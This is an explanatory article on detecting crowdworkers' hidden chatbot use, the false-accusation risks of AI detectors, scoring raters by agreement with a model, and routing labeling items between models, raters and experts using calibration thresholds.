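Some projects block pasting. Xu and Malkin tried this with 51 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk) and estimated that at least 27.5% may still have used a language model. They also found that 29% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that asked for an explanation. Blocking paste may have led some people who would have used a chatbot to do careless work instead.

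Commercial monitoring can go well beyond the task page. Mercor required Katya, the writer in 凤凰网's feature, to install monitoring software on her computer before she could start. bianet reports that in April 2026, workers filed several federal class actions against Mercor after a security breach exposed screenshots of their computers, a risk that honest raters also face.

### Similar answers and AI-text detectors

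Software can also compare raters' answers with one another. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected chatbot answers to the open question had an average similarity of 0.54 on an embedding measure, compared with 0.35 for the others. When the survey asked whom participants would like to have dinner with, 16 of 46 suspected chatbot users named a scientist, usually Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, while only one of the other participants named a scientist.

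Near-duplicate checks can catch several accounts that submit the same text and people who rely on the same model. But they also flag raters who follow the same template or give the only sensible short answer. In a project where raters edit drafts from one model, they could flag nearly everyone.

Multiple-choice labels contain no text to compare. For these, *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring how well workers' answers match one another after taking the model's answers into account. Suppose a model calls 100 comments "toxic," and two raters each disagree with it on 20 of them. If their disagreements were random, they would overlap on about four comments. If they overlap on 12, the raters have probably noticed something that the model missed. The method does not treat agreement with the model as evidence of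 cheating, because an honest rater will often agree with a good model.

The last check, an AI-text detector, estimates the probability that a model wrote a passage. Velutharambath and colleagues cite research showing that detectors become much less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text, and that text written by a person and a model together is even harder to classify. Only 5 of the 44 researchers who had seen model-written answers used a detector.

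OpenAI's projects also forbid chatbots, according to internal guidelines reported by 404 Media and quoted in International Business Times. Reviewers who audit other contractors must judge "the overall pattern, not one clue." The guidelines list repetitive phrasing, heavy use of em dashes and fast turnaround as warning signs, all of which have innocent explanations. Xu and Malkin point to evidence that people now use more of the words that language models favor, which makes it harder to identify chatbot use by style.

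Poor English can also mislead reviewers. A researcher quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* investigated survey-takers who looked like bots and found people abroad who spoke little English and wanted the money. They may have broken other rules, but they had not used bots.

Someone determined enough can evade all of these checks.

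### How many raters use chatbots

The first well-known estimate came from Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. They asked MTurk workers to summarize research abstracts and estimated that 33% to 46% had used a language model. The sample was only 46 summaries by 44 workers, according to *Some Crowdworkers Are Using ChatGPT to Generate Data*. A classifier gave 15 summaries (33%) at least a 98% chance of coming from ChatGPT, and 21 (46%) at least a 50% chance. Summarizing is also well suited to chatbots, so the estimate is weak evidence about other tasks.

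A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated the rate of language model use at around 30% on a summarization task. Asking workers not to use models and making it harder to do so, for example by blocking paste, cut that by about half. However, workers who were asked not to use models wrote summaries with fewer of the essential keywords, so a buyer who only wants good summaries might prefer ones written by a chatbot.

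More recent estimates vary widely. The table compares Xu and Malkin's mid-2025 survey and Zhang and colleagues' study with a 2026 preprint by the survey platform Prolific and outside academics. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes the preprint.

| | What counted as suspicious | MTurk | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin | Patterns of pasting, or admitting to model use | 84% | 8% (Prolific) |
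| Prolific's preprint | Text that a person probably didn't write | 16% | Under 1% (12 companies) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Failing any of five tests for AI agents | 41% | 6% to 20% (six platforms) |

MTurk is much worse than its rivals in all the studies. It stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026. Some of the remaining variation comes from differences in definitions. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, distinguish a person who gets help from a chatbot, an agent that completes a survey when a person gives it the link, and an agent that maintains its own platform account without human involvement. They argue that Westwood demonstrated only the second. One author works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction is useful. A vendor that interviews its raters and checks their identity is at less risk from independent agents than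 from a real expert with a chatbot open in another window.

Prolific's preprint shouldn't reassure that vendor much. Prolific's detector caught all 125 test surveys completed by chatbots and flagged none of the 124 completed by people, but with a sample that small, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 2%. Westwood objects that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and hasn't let outsiders test the detector.

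Survey-takers also have different incentives from expert raters. Zhang and colleagues report that their tests never detected one agent, whose designer knew all of the tests. They consider this threat small because the agent cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. That cost would do little to deter a rater on a task like Katya's, which took several hours, because Mercor's recruiter advertised work from $45 an hour.

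The evidence from commercial labeling is mostly testimony. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that several contractors lost their jobs for using AI to do their work. One worker claimed that colleagues use AI "all the time" and that people are removed from projects for it just as often. No figure for the rate of cheating is public, and since some of OpenAI's projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors, even a low rate would produce many such stories.

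### Why a good detector accuses innocent people

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 raters secretly use a chatbot, and that a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the honest raters. It flags 90 chatbot users and 45 of the 900 honest raters, so a third of the 135 raters it flags are honest.

That share depends heavily on how common cheating is:

| Cheaters among 1,000 raters | Cheaters flagged | Honest raters flagged | Innocent share of those flagged |
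|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 49 | 73% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 33% |
| 400 | 360 | 30 | 8% |

When two vendors use the same detector, a larger share of accusations will be false at the vendor that recruits carefully and has fewer cheaters.

Repeated testing increases the number of honest raters who are wrongly flagged. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of honest batches and checks 20 batches from each rater, it will flag about 64% of honest raters at least once, assuming its mistakes are independent. The mistakes will probably cluster on the same people, such as those who write formally or always draft elsewhere. Fewer honest raters will then be flagged, but some will be flagged repeatedly.

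Adding more detectors also flags more honest raters if failing any one of them is enough. Zhang and colleagues' best check flagged no one in their in-person group, but all five together flagged 2.4%. Requiring two checks to agree would protect honest raters better if the checks use different kinds of evidence. A text detector and a reviewer who looks for em dashes both judge writing style, so they may flag the same polished writer.

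A vendor should also require stronger evidence to fire raters than to exclude their work. Excluding the work of all 135 flagged raters loses some good labels, but firing them would take away the income of 45 honest people. In Velutharambath and colleagues' survey, 57% of the researchers who had seen model-written answers excluded them, 39% rejected the submissions, and 39% blocked the workers. Another 27% kept suspect answers in the dataset with a flag, which is reasonable when the evidence is weak.

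### Time limits, scores and removal

Raters' accounts suggest that the rules often feel arbitrary. These accounts come mostly from people with a grievance, so they can't show how common a problem is.

Data workers often complain about time limits. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) quotes a Guardian report on Sawyer, a rater for Google's AI products, who felt pressure to complete dozens of tasks a day within ten minutes each. According to Privacy International, workers in Venezuela and Colombia told investigators that their timers often left no room for bathroom breaks. The union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. More than half of those with a time estimate for their tasks felt it was often too short for accurate work, and 87% said they regularly received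 tasks they hadn't been adequately trained for.

A short time limit gives raters a reason to use a chatbot. It also makes it harder to tell who used one, because everyone has to work fast. Honest raters may come under suspicion when they hurry to avoid losing pay for slow work.

Other complaints are about workers being removed from platforms. In Glassdoor's *After 2 Years, Removed From Platform, No Warning or Explanation* (2025), an anonymous reviewer describes losing access to DataAnnotation. Nobody can verify the review, and others on the same page are more favorable. Bitter (2026) reports in *Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours, chaotic scheduling* that contractors who worked for Uber's AI training business, some of them on Google projects, also described opaque dismissals to Business Insider.

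Some of the raters who complain did use AI. One former contractor showed 404 Media what they described as a termination letter about the "authenticity" of their work, and admitted turning to AI for "a little boost." Two of 404 Media's sources had worked for Mercor. A Mercor spokesperson replied that the company's contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it removes people immediately when it confirms a violation. The reply doesn't cover what counts as confirmation or whether a rater can appeal.

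OpenAI's reviewers are instructed not to tell contractors why they suspect AI use, because people who know the signs can hide them more easily. Zhang and colleagues' tests support this reasoning, since the only agent that went completely undetected was the one whose designer knew the checks. But a rater who is told only that her work seems inauthentic won't know to explain that she pasted it from her own notes.

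A live test could avoid this problem because the vendor wouldn't have to reveal its methods. The vendor would pay the accused rater to do a similar task on a video call. Suppose that 95% of honest raters pass, as do 20% of cheaters, some of whom can do the work. Of the 135 people flagged in the example, the test would clear about 43 of the 45 honest raters and 18 of the 90 cheaters. The vendor would then remove 72 cheaters and about two honest raters. At half an hour each, the tests would take about 68 hours, which seems a modest effort to keep 43 good raters.

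Some vendors already offer a formal appeal. HumanSignal's *Conduct & confidentiality* page lists guides to its quality thresholds and to disputing rejected tasks or account actions. An appeal helps most if the reviewer judges the evidence before seeing the detector's score, because the score can anchor the reviewer as a pre-label anchors a rater.

### When model use is misconduct

MTurk's *Acceptable Use Policy* bans workers from using bots or scripts to complete tasks because "it's not human intelligence," and workers who do so may lose their accounts. The *Community Guidelines* (2023) of Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, require workers to complete all tasks themselves.

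But other projects give raters a model to use, as Meta did for SAM and Llama 3. Pareto, another vendor, forbids raters from using AI to replace human judgment "unless explicitly instructed in our Project Guidelines."

Two raters might each submit a 280-word answer with 14 words of their own, one by editing a draft the vendor supplied and the other by secretly using a chatbot. The answers could be identical, but the buyer knows much more about the first. The vendor has the original draft and knows which model wrote it, so it can count the edits, plant errors and compare the result with a blind control arm. It can also set a price that reflects the shorter working time. With the second answer, the buyer pays for writing the rater didn't do and may use it as a sample of unassisted human work. If that answer ends up in the control arm, it will make the supplied drafts look less influential than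 they are.

Raters who secretly use a chatbot can also leak confidential material. HumanSignal warns its contractors that many projects involve non-public data from AI companies, and that they may not share task content outside the platform. Pasting a client's prompt into an outside chatbot would break this rule, even if the rater ignored the chatbot's answer.

The misconduct is therefore mainly concealment and breaking the agreed procedure, and it is a poor guide to how much the rater thought. Pareto's ban also covers grammar extensions, so a chemist who works out an answer herself and has software correct her English has broken the rule. A rater on an assisted project who accepts 50 drafts without reading them has used the model as instructed, so a search for unauthorized chatbots won't find him.

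## Scoring raters by their agreement with a model

A vendor that caught every unauthorized use of a chatbot still wouldn't know whose labels are right. It can check raters against gold items, but experts have to make those. A cheaper check is to run a model on the items the raters label and count how often each rater agrees with it. But raters can raise this score by copying the model, and a rater who is more accurate than the model loses points each time she correctly labels an item it got wrong.

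### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Statisticians could score raters without known answers long before anyone used a model for it. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, worked on patient records, where the true answer is often unavailable. Their method gives each rater a confusion matrix, which shows how often the rater chooses each label for each true class. For example:

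| | Rater says "cyclist" | Rater says "no cyclist" |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist in the image | 95% | 5% |
| No cyclist | 30% | 70% |

This rater rarely misses a cyclist but often reports one that isn't there, which a single accuracy figure would hide.

Filling in the matrix requires the true labels, and estimating the true labels requires the matrix. The algorithm therefore starts with a guess, usually the majority vote, and alternates between two steps:

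1. The M-step treats the current guesses as the truth, weighted by their probabilities, and calculates each rater's error rates and how common each class is.
2. The E-step uses those rates to recalculate the probability of each label for each item.

In the E-step, the probability that an item belongs to class k is proportional to:

(share of items in class k) × (product, over raters, of the chance of the label each one gave if k is true)

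Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal each label the same 200 images. Assume that "yes" and "no" are equally common in every row of the table, so one accuracy figure per rater is enough.

| Votes | Images |
|---|---|
| All three agree | 90 |
| Only Cal disagrees | 42 |
| Only Ben disagrees | 42 |
| Only Ana disagrees | 26 |

Ana matches the majority on 174 images (87%), and Ben and Cal each match it on 158 (79%). When the other two outvote Ana, the odds in favor of her answer are 0.87/0.13, or 6.7, against (0.79/0.21)², or 14.2, for theirs. That gives her a 32% chance of being right. The next M-step uses this figure, and so on:

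| Round | Ana's accuracy | Ben's and Cal's accuracy | Chance that Ana is right when outvoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.0% | 79.0% | 32% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 74.4% | 41% |
| 7 | 86.6% | 71.4% | 51% |
| Final | 90.0% | 70.0% | 62% |

From the seventh round on, Ana's answer wins even when Ben and Cal both disagree with her. She gets this much weight because Ben and Cal agree with each other on only 58% of images, while each agrees with Ana on 66%. If the final estimates are right, Ana's labels are 90% accurate and the majority's are 86.8%. Dawid and Skene describe the algorithm as "slow but sure," though *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018) notes that it finds only a local optimum, so a bad starting guess can lead to a bad answer.

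The method needs at least three raters. *Measuring the reliability of clinical data* points out that the ratings of two fallible observers aren't enough to determine their error rates, and the same is true of one rater and one model. If they agree on 79.4% of yes-or-no items, the rater could be 92% accurate and the model 85%, or the other way around.

### CROWDLAB and the weight of a classifier

A model can supply the missing votes when most items have only one or two human labels. Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller (2022), in *CROWDLAB*, combine raters' labels with a classifier, a model that gives each possible label a probability. The probability of a label is a weighted average:

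p = (w_M × p_M + Σ w_j × p_j) / (w_M + Σ w_j)

Here p_M is the classifier's probability, and p_j is the probability implied by rater j's answer. If raters match the majority 90% of the time on average, a rater's "yes" counts as a 90% probability of "yes." The weights are:

w_j = 1 − (1 − s_j) / (1 − b)

w_M = [1 − (1 − a_M) / (1 − b)] × √(average number of labels per item)

In these formulas, s_j is how often rater j agrees with other raters, a_M is how often the classifier matches the majority, and b is how often someone would match the majority by always choosing the most common label. A rater whose s_j is no higher than b gets a weight of zero.

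Suppose b is 0.5, raters agree with one another 85% of the time, the classifier matches the majority 90% of the time, and items have two labels on average. Each rater's weight is 0.7 and the classifier's is about 1.13. If one rater says "yes" and the classifier gives "yes" only a 20% chance, the combined probability of "yes" is 47%, so the resulting label is "no." If a second rater also says "yes," the probability rises to 59% and the label changes to "yes."

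CROWDLAB also scores the raters. Part of each score is how often the rater agrees with CROWDLAB's final labels on items that several people labeled. The rest (about 45% in this example) is the average combined probability of the labels the rater chose. On an image that nobody else labeled, the rater's "yes" counts as 0.47 in that average. If she had chosen "no," the label the classifier predicted, it would have counted as 0.84.

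Goh and colleagues, who work at the data-quality company Cleanlab, tested CROWDLAB on 10,000 small photographs with known classes. In the main test, the 511 raters averaged 90.9% accuracy and the better of two classifiers reached 94.0%. Among the 300 majority labels that CROWDLAB trusted least, errors were 17.8 times as common as in a random sample. The ratio was 11.0 for Dawid–Skene and 16.9 for the classifier's confidence alone, so most of the benefit seems to have come from a good classifier. Dropping the separate weights for each rater made the results only slightly worse.

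Adding the classifier as another rater lowered Dawid–Skene's figure from 11.0 to 9.2, although Goh and colleagues report that this step helped overall. The classifier had learned from the raters' majority labels, so its vote wasn't independent of theirs, which may explain the drop.

These results are good evidence that a classifier helps find wrong labels, but much weaker evidence for using it to judge people whose pay depends on the score. The raters labeled the photographs before the classifier existed, so they couldn't have copied it.

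### A careful rater fails and a copier passes

Take a yes-or-no task with a model that is 85% accurate, and a careful rater who is 92% accurate and makes her mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.92 × 0.85 + 0.08 × 0.15 = 0.794

A second rater who copies the model on every item agrees with it 100% of the time and is 85% accurate. A project that requires 80% agreement would keep him and dismiss the careful rater.

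The careful rater differs from the model on 206 of every 1,000 items, and she is right on 138 of them. Most of the disagreements that lower her score are therefore corrections that the project should want. A rater who doesn't copy the model would have to be at least 92.9% accurate to reach 80% agreement, and even a perfect rater would score only 85%.

A mediocre rater can pass the cutoff more easily. Someone who is 75% accurate working alone can reach 80% agreement by copying the model on 39% of items, which raises their accuracy to about 79%.

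The careful rater would meet the cutoff on about half of all 100-item batches, because the result is nearly random in samples this small. Suppose a project starts with 80 raters like her and 20 copiers, and removes anyone who fails a batch. About 39 careful raters remain after one batch and about 19 after two. All 20 copiers remain and now make up about half the workforce, while the average agreement score has risen.

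### When two votes are really one

Dawid–Skene doesn't solve this problem, because its key assumption is that once the true label is fixed, one rater's answer gives no information about another's. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this "a simplified version of reality," though a very useful one. A later method, GLAD, also accounts for the difficulty of each item. In GLAD, a rater with ability α labels an item of ease β correctly with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ)). GLAD still treats the remaining errors as independent.

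If the algorithm receives labels from the careful rater, the model and the copier, the model and the copier form the majority on every item. The first M-step therefore estimates that both are 100% accurate and that the careful rater is 79.4% accurate. The E-step then gives the model's labels a probability of 1, and the estimates stop changing.

Knowing everyone's true accuracy wouldn't help either. Suppose the careful rater says "no" while the model and the copier say "yes." The careful rater's 92% accuracy gives odds of 11.5 (0.92/0.08) for "no," and the model's 85% accuracy gives odds of 5.7 (0.85/0.15) for "yes." The copier adds no evidence, so "yes" has a 33% chance of being right. Counting the copier as independent squares the model's odds to 32.1 and raises that chance to 74%.

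In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) give a three-judge example in which the same mistake produces near-certainty in the wrong label. They also prove that adding judges doesn't always help. Their alternative method estimates how strongly each pair of judges tends to vote together, and it outperformed the classical methods on three real tasks.

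Nobody has to cheat for votes to overlap. Models learn from similar data, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measures how little independent evidence a panel of model judges can provide. A standard formula for this, named after the statistician Leslie Kish, is:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

A panel of nine judges with an average correlation (ρ) of 0.44 provides about as much information as two independent votes. The study finds that established ways of combining votes can't make up the difference.

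Repeated checks have the same weakness because judges can share a bias. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, describe judges who favor a longer answer because of its length. Asking another judge to confirm the label may only repeat that bias, and a method that assumes the judgments are independent can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label. Collecting a new label can sometimes resolve the question when further confirmations can't.

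### Learning what the model would say

Once raters know that agreement affects their pay, they have a reason to predict the model's label instead of judging the item. A rater may be 70% sure that a comment is harmless but 90% sure that the model will label it toxic. She is likely to score higher by answering "toxic," even though "harmless" is probably the correct label. Raters can learn to predict the model's labels without seeing them. For example, if a rater's score drops whenever she prefers short answers, she can learn to pick long ones.

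Agreement scores also penalize raters who read an item differently for good reasons. Suppose a quarter of the comments in a batch use a word that some readers find insulting and others find friendly. Two equally careful raters each match the model on 90% of the other comments. On the comments with that word, the rater who shares the model's reading matches it 80% of the time, and the other matches it 20% of the time. Their overall scores are 87.5% and 72.5%, so an 80% cutoff would remove the second rater.

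Dawid–Skene would give that rater a high error rate too, because it assumes each comment has one true label. If the buyer wants to know how different groups read the comments, her labels may be the most valuable in the batch.

### Gold items that the model gets wrong

The simplest defense is to have experts label items without seeing the model's answers, then score raters separately on the items the model got right and the ones it got wrong.

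| | Model right | Model wrong | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful rater | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Copier | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Rater who always contradicts the model | 0% | 100% | 50% |

The last row shows why the gold set needs both kinds of item. If every gold item is a model failure, raters can learn to answer the opposite of the model. The mediocre rater who copied 39% of his answers would score only about 46% on the model's failures.

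If the model is 85% accurate, experts would have to label about 133 random items to find 20 of those failures. If they instead judge items on which the careful rater and the model disagree, they need only about 30, because the model is wrong on two-thirds of those items. This method misses mistakes that the rater and the model share, so the gold set should also include some random items.

Items that a model gets wrong may also be hard for people, so projects should base the pass mark on how trusted raters do on the same items. They also need to recheck these items whenever the model changes, since a new version may answer them correctly. A rater who secretly uses a different chatbot may still pass a test built around this model's mistakes.

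Another defense is to hide the model's labels until raters have finished, though raters can still ask a chatbot, which may give much the same answers. On projects that show pre-labels by design, agreement partly measures how much the pre-labels sway the rater, so undercorrection and overcorrection rates are better measures of the rater's work.

### Rewarding information the model doesn't have

Zhang and colleagues' 2025 method is meant for crowdsourced data contaminated by language models. It builds on peer prediction, which scores people by how well their answers predict other people's. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which applies the idea to language models, explains that honest and informative answers better predict what others will say. Ordinary peer prediction fails if many raters copy the same model, because their answers predict one another very well.

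Zhang and colleagues therefore compare raters only within groups of questions that have the same model label. For a yes-or-no task, the procedure is:

1. The buyer has a model answer the questions.
2. Software picks a question that a rater and a peer both answered, and adds one point if their answers match.
3. It picks another question the peer answered, with the same model label, and subtracts one point if the peer's answer to it matches the rater's answer to the first.
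4. It repeats this over many questions and averages the results.

The subtraction removes chance agreement, as kappa does. Someone who always answers "not toxic" will match peers as often on the wrong question as on the right one, so the average is near zero. A copier's average is also near zero because their answer never varies within a group.

The table applies this to the earlier raters, assuming that "yes" and "no" are equally common and that the peers are careful raters who are 92% accurate.

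| | Accuracy | Agreement with the model | Score beyond the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful rater | 92% | 79.4% | 0.18 |
| Weaker independent rater | 75% | 67.5% | 0.11 |
| Copier | 85% | 100% | 0 |

The rater who copies the model's labels scores lowest, although he is more accurate than the weaker rater. His labels add nothing for a buyer who already has the model's. Because the score measures added information, it doesn't estimate a rater's accuracy.

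A real copier might use a different model from the buyer's, or get a different answer from the same one. The method works against every kind of cheating only if the buyer's model labels account for nearly everything that the cheaters' labels share with one another and with the truth. A weaker assumption is enough against simple cheating, in which a rater answers some items honestly and copies or guesses on the rest. The assumption is that, after accounting for the buyer's model labels, two careful raters' labels have more in common than those of two copiers, or of a copier and a careful rater.

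Zhang and colleagues checked these assumptions on 3,459 social media comments and 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers, with labels from five language models. The strong assumption generally failed, but the weaker one generally held if the buyer used the same model as the copier. The exception, which is worrying for commercial work, was that two sets of GPT-4 answers on the chatbot comparisons still had slightly more in common than two people's answers did.

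The researchers then replaced some of the real raters with simulated cheaters, who copied a model, guessed at random or nearly always gave the most common label. The table shows how often each method ranked a real rater above a cheater, averaged over different mixes of cheaters. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Task and model copied | Agreement between raters | Dawid–Skene | Zhang and colleagues' method |
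|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, GPT-4 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Toxic comments, Mistral | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Chatbot comparisons, GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Chatbot comparisons, GPT-3.5 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.91 |

Dawid–Skene sometimes did better, especially when cheaters were few or used different models and so were easier to tell apart from the other raters, but the new method was more dependable. When cheaters copied GPT-4 on the chatbot comparisons, the new method scored 0.77 at the bottom tenth of the mixes, while Dawid–Skene scored 0.41, worse than chance.

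Having the model label half of the questions was usually enough to beat ordinary peer prediction. If the buyer doesn't know which model raters might be using, the researchers suggest calculating the score against each candidate model and keeping the lowest score.

At a score of 0.85, the method still ranks a cheater above a real rater in 15% of pairs, which is far too often to justify dismissing anyone. The real raters may have included some actual cheaters, so the true performance is uncertain. The simulated copiers also did not blend a model's answers with their own judgment, and all five models are now old. If newer models are much more accurate than people, the method could reward raters for sharing human mistakes.

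The method doesn't fully protect minority readings either. A rater with an uncommon reading will match few peers, though she can still score well if some of them share it. A project could compare raters within language or regional groups if each group has enough people.

### Triage, but not pay

Agreement with a model is a reasonable way to decide whose work to inspect first if the questions have right answers, raters haven't seen the model's labels, and experts have measured the model's accuracy. A rater with low agreement could be careless or could be better than the model, and an expert can usually tell which by checking a small sample of the disagreements. If an expert judges 30 items on which a rater and an 85% accurate model disagree, without knowing who gave which label, a careful rater who is better than the model should be right on about 20. A rater who is only 60% accurate should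 be right on about 6.

Unusually high agreement can also signal a problem. A perfect rater would match this model on about 85% of items, and over 1,000 items her score would rarely exceed 87% or 88% by chance. A rater who matches it on 95% is either copying or making many of the same mistakes. An honest rater can make the same mistakes, for instance when the guidelines lead people and the model to the same wrong answers, so reviewers should check the items the model is known to get wrong before anyone accuses the rater.

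Pay is different because it gives raters a reason to change their answers. If the project paid a bonus for each 100-item batch with at least 80% agreement, the careful rater would miss about half of her bonuses and the copier would collect all of his. A bonus based on the balanced gold items would favor the careful rater instead. For subjective labels, agreement with the model shouldn't affect pay. A reviewer who questions a subjective label should ask the rater for her reasons before calling it an error.

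## Deciding which items go to a model, a rater or an expert

Agreement with a model also helps with routing, because the items on which models or raters disagree are the most likely to need an expert. Good routing reserves expensive experts for the items where they make a difference. However, no person reviews the labels that are accepted automatically, so any errors in them go unseen.

### Signals that an item needs a person

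The easiest signal to obtain is the model's confidence, which can be the probability it assigns to its own answer or a score it generates when prompted to rate its confidence.

Another signal is disagreement between models. Suppose two models each get 90% of yes-or-no items right. If their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of items, and 98.8% of those shared answers are right. If they share half their errors, they agree on 90% of items, but only 94.4% of the shared answers are right. Similar models therefore leave fewer items to review, but the answers they agree on are less reliable.

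Projects can also escalate items to experts when raters disagree. Beck, Steinberg and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing data gaps in sustainability reporting*, did this to collect greenhouse gas figures from 139 company reports. GPT-4 extracted the figures, and two non-experts checked each report independently. For 83 reports, they agreed on every entry and flagged nothing as unclear, so those reports needed no further review. The other 56 went to two pairs of experts, who agreed on 28. All four experts settled the remaining 28 in person.

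Experts did not have to review 60% of the reports, but agreement may have been easy on many of them, since 69 of the 139 contained no figures that met the project's rules. Both non-experts also saw GPT-4's values, and the researchers acknowledge that people may have tended to confirm them. The researchers advise users with doubts to analyze only the reports that experts reviewed.

Topic and stakes matter even when an item looks easy. An expert is worth the money if:

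(model's error rate − expert's error rate) × cost of an error > expert's extra price

An expert might charge $15 per label and make almost no mistakes. If a wrong label costs the project $100, the expert is worth paying once the model's chance of error exceeds about 15%. If a wrong label about a drug dose costs $5,000, the cutoff is about 0.3%. Showing that a model has an error rate below that would take well over a thousand expert labels, so it's simpler to send all drug questions to experts.

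### What calibration means

A model is calibrated if it is right as often as its confidence suggests, so 90% of the labels it gives with 90% confidence should be correct. Suppose experts label 1,000 random items blind, and the project compares their answers with the model's:

| Model's average confidence | Items | Model right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 600 | 90% | 8 points |
| 85% | 250 | 75% | 10 points |
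| 65% | 150 | 60% | 5 points |

The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy weighted by the number of items, is about 8 points. A project that relied on the model's confidence scores would expect 12 errors among the 600 most confident labels, but there are 60.

Real gaps between a model's confidence and its accuracy can be larger. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) had models choose the better of two chatbot answers and compared their choices with the human majority's. GPT-4 Turbo matched the majority 72% of the time, but the probabilities it gave its choices were off by an average of 22 percentage points, mostly because they were too high. Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, had a gap of 37 points.

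For routing, calibration matters less than whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that reports 72% confidence on every item and is right on 72% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which items to send to people. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than random. GPT-4 Turbo scored only 0.55 when Jung and colleagues asked it to state its confidence, and 0.64 when they used its probabilities.

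The researchers got better results by imitating a panel of raters. They prompted the model five times, each time with five examples of choices by a different person, and averaged the probabilities, so confidence falls when the imitated raters disagree. This method raised GPT-4 Turbo's AUROC to 0.72 and cut its calibration error to 9.5 points.

A model's own certainty was more useful for satellite images. In *Toward Integrating ChatGPT Into Satellite Image Annotation Workflows* (2025), Beck, Kemeter and colleagues compared 15 human and automated annotators with an expert on a land-use task. In a simulation, sending people only the images with low certainty scores cut the total cost by more than half, with minimal loss of quality. In his dissertation, *Improving Annotation Quality* (2025), Beck concludes that a model's self-reported uncertainty can reduce the need for experts. Stated certainty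 may have worked for land use and not for chatbot replies because land use usually has a right answer, while a choice between two replies is partly a matter of taste. A project should test a model's stated certainty on the project's own items before relying on it.

### Choosing a threshold

The basic procedure is:

1. Draw a random sample of items from the batch, and have experts label them blind.
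2. Run the model on the same items and sort them by its confidence.
3. Find the lowest confidence threshold at which the model's error rate is acceptable, with a margin for chance.
4. Accept the model's label above the threshold, unless the topic requires a person.
5. Send the rest to raters, and escalate an item to an expert if confidence is very low, raters disagree or a rater asks for help.
6. Audit a random sample of the accepted labels in every batch.

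Jung and colleagues show how to set the margin in step 3. They start with a very high threshold and lower it gradually. At each threshold, they calculate an upper bound on the true rate of disagreement with people, and they stop before the bound exceeds the limit.

Suppose a team wants at least 90% agreement and accepts a 10% risk of missing that target. At one threshold, the model labels 200 of the sample items, and 12 of its labels (6%) differ from the human labels. The upper bound on the disagreement rate is about 9%, so the threshold passes. At a lower threshold, the model labels 300 items, and 27 labels (9%) differ. The upper bound is now about 11.5%, which exceeds the 10% disagreement limit, so the team should keep the higher threshold.

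The table shows the results without this margin. Each method had 1,000 runs, with a target of 90% agreement for summaries and 85% for chatbot answers. The first three rows use GPT-4 Turbo alone. The last starts with Mistral 7B and moves to GPT-3.5, then GPT-4 Turbo, whenever the current model's confidence is too low.

| Threshold | Summaries labeled | Runs that met the target | Chatbot answers labeled | Runs that met the target |
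|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Confidence equal to the target | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| Observed agreement on 500 items | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Upper bound, three models | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

With the observed rate and no margin, about half of the runs missed the target. With the upper bound, runs met the target about as often as guaranteed, and the three-model system still labeled a similar share of items. On chatbot answers, GPT-4 Turbo made only 17.5% of the system's judgments.

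The guarantee covers average agreement across the items the models label, but not agreement within each topic. It also doesn't cover the remaining items, because the system abstains on those instead of sending them to people. Raters disagreed more on these items, with an average of 82% choosing the majority answer, compared with 90% on items the system labeled. For some of them, an expert's label may be only one of several defensible answers.

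### A batch of 10,000 items

Suppose a project routes a batch as follows:

| | Items | Accuracy | Errors | Price per item | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted automatically | 7,000 | 97% | 210 | $0.01 | $70 |
| Raters | 2,500 | 88% | 300 | $1 | $2,500 |
| Experts | 500 | 95% | 25 | $15 | $7,500 |
| Whole batch | 10,000 | 94.65% | 535 | | $10,070 |

Experts would charge $150,000 to label everything. Raters would charge $10,000, almost the same as routing would cost, but their labels would probably be worse. If raters got 95% of the easy items right, 88% of the middle group and 70% of the hardest, their overall accuracy would be 92%.

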